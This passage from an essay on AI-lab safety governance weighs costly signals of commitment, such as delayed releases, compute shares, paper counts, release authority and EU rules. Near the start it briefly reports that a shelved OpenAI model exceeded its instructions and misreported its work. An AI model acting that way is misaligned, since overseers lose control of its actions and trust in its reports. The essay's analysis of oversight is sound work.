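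The decision was costly because OpenAI had already paid to develop the model and was weeks from selling access to it. OpenAI also confirmed it only after the Wall Street Journal had reported it, which makes a publicity motive less likely.

OpenAI may also have had commercial reasons for the decision, though. A model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is a bad product, and customers who gave it access to their files might have sued. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so it may have lost only about a month. Still, a company that cared only about sales could have released the weaker model and fixed it later. The decision is good evidence that safety tests could stop a launch at OpenAI, at least this time.

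The decision added nothing to OpenAI's count of papers or safety staff. It also could not affect OpenAI's July grade, because the Future of Life Institute had stopped collecting evidence on 3 June.

Anthropic has also made sacrifices that the counts miss. The institute reports that the company refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model, because it was concerned about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. The graders still criticised some of its other military work. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a company that sometimes does admirable things at substantial sacrifice and sometimes does deeply disappointing ones. A single number for the company's commitment would hide this mixed record.

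One decision at each company isn't enough evidence to tell which is more committed, partly because labs don't all face the same choices. A lab whose models have passed every test has had no reason to shelve one, and another lab may have delayed a model without telling anyone.

### Ranking signals by cost

To compare different acts as costly signals, imagine a lab that spends $40 billion a year on computing power, pays each researcher $1 million a year and expects its next model to bring in $1 billion a month. If it does not care about safety, these acts would cost it roughly the following:

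| Act | Approximate cost | How the lab could reduce the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Appointing an unpaid adviser | Almost nothing, unless the adviser resigns in protest | Ignore the advice |
| Publishing a paper that takes two researchers three months | $500,000 | Choose a topic that improves its products |
| Hiring a safety researcher | $1 million a year | Give the researcher product work |
| Giving 1% of computing power to safety | $400 million a year | Count product work as safety |
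| Delaying a release by one month | $1 billion, plus part of its lead over competitors | Delay a model that would have sold badly |

Which of the last two costs more depends on their size, since 5% of the computing power would cost $2 billion a year, more than the delay. The gap between the cheap acts and the expensive ones is much larger, with a month's delay costing as much as 2,000 papers.

If a reputation for safety were worth $100 million a year to this lab, the lab would gain by hiring 50 safety researchers for show, but not by giving up 1% of its computing power or delaying a model by a month.

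The figures are invented, but the comparison would be similar for any lab with revenue and computing costs in the tens of billions. Ten safety researchers could be a large sacrifice for a small start-up, so the same headcount is stronger evidence of commitment there. For the same reason, a lack of safety staff is less damning at a small company than at a large one, though this doesn't excuse a company with xAI's resources.

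The ranking is a guide to what a lab is willing to give up, but not a good measure of how much safer its models become. An inexpensive paper may contain a method that prevents a disaster, while an expensive delay may achieve nothing if the company releases the same model a month later.

### Whether scorecards encourage publication

Labs now have a direct reason to care about their paper counts, because the counts contribute to public grades. If all indicators had equal weight, a lab that went from an F to an A on safety research would raise its overall score by 4 ÷ 24, or about 0.17 points. That would probably lift xAI from an F to a D-. A company near the top would gain little from publishing more, because its grades already reflect a large body of research.

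There is some evidence that companies pay attention to the index. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that its survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions". He added that more than half of the companies had answered the latest survey, after showing little or no interest at first. But Tegmark has an obvious interest in the index being influential, and participation has not risen since December 2025.

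Companies can also answer a survey without publishing more research. The institute launched the index in November 2024. The companies it now covers published 40 safety papers in 2024 and 41 in 2025. Anthropic's total rose from 11 to 20, but the other companies' combined total fell from 29 to 21. In the first five months of 2026, the pace rose to about 58 papers a year. Labs may have responded to the index with a delay, or they may have found it easier to write papers once AI could do more of the work. The counts fit both explanations equally well.

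Labs face more explicit pressure to increase safety headcounts. On its website, the Future of Life Institute lists ways for companies to raise their scores "with relatively modest effort", and its first recommendation to xAI is to build a substantial safety team. The advice is sensible if xAI recruits capable people and listens to them, but the company could also appear to follow it by changing job titles.

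### Other measures and who could check them

Safety's share of a lab's spending or computing power would measure sacrifice better than a count of papers. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a 2024 paper in Science, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others called on large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use, so that spending on safety would be comparable to spending on capabilities. For a company with a $30 billion research budget, that would be at least $10 billion a year, far more than a few dozen papers cost.

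Under such a rule, companies would have an even stronger incentive to stretch the definition of safety, and people would dispute which costs count as safety, as they already do with papers. Suppose the company with the $30 billion budget spends $1 billion on research into alignment and dangerous capabilities, and $9 billion on training that makes its models both more helpful and less harmful. If all of that counts as safety, the company meets the one-third target exactly. If only the research counts, its safety share is about 3%.

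Financial auditors could check the total if companies included it in their audited accounts. Listed companies must publish such accounts, and Anthropic has filed to become a listed company, but the accounts don't have to include a figure for safety, and auditors would need a definition of what counts as safety to confirm one. Computing power may be easier to check, because companies can record which team ran each job and how many chips it used. Anthropic plans to keep central records of all its critical AI development activities. An outside reviewer with access to such records could add up the computing power safety research received without publishing anything about the experiments. This check would have settled the argument over whether OpenAI gave its Superalignment team the chips it had promised.

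Another useful measure is who has documented authority to stop a release, which is easier for outsiders to assess because a company can publish its rules. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is good enough and whether to go ahead. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that competitors pose similar risks anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body whose members have no financial stake in the company, must also approve the risk report. Anthropic also promises to commission an outside review about once a year of whether it followed its main procedures.

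That review covers procedure only, so a company could make a reckless decision and still pass if it followed the required steps. A company can also remove written authority by revising the document that grants it. Anthropic issued eight versions of its policy between September 2023 and May 2026. Some revisions strengthened oversight, including one in April 2026 that let the trust approve the choice of outside reviewers and request reviews itself. But the board can approve further changes after consulting the trust, so the rules last only as long as the board wants to keep them. A record of stopped releases would be more convincing, provided a reviewer could confirm why they were stopped.

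The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to regulating what companies give up for safety. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to give the people who manage severe risks appropriate resources, including staff, money, information and computing power. Hiring researchers without giving them computing power would not meet this commitment.

The code does not set a minimum amount, however, and a company and a regulator may disagree about what is appropriate. Anthropic's policy is similarly vague, requiring its Responsible Scaling Officer to oversee the allocation of "sufficient resources". The European Commission's AI Office can ask companies for information that the public never sees, so it is better placed to compare their spending than anyone compiling a scorecard from outside. If it published rough ranges for each company, such as whether safety received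 less than 1%, 1% to 5% or more than 5% of research computing power, outsiders could make a comparison that paper counts don't allow.
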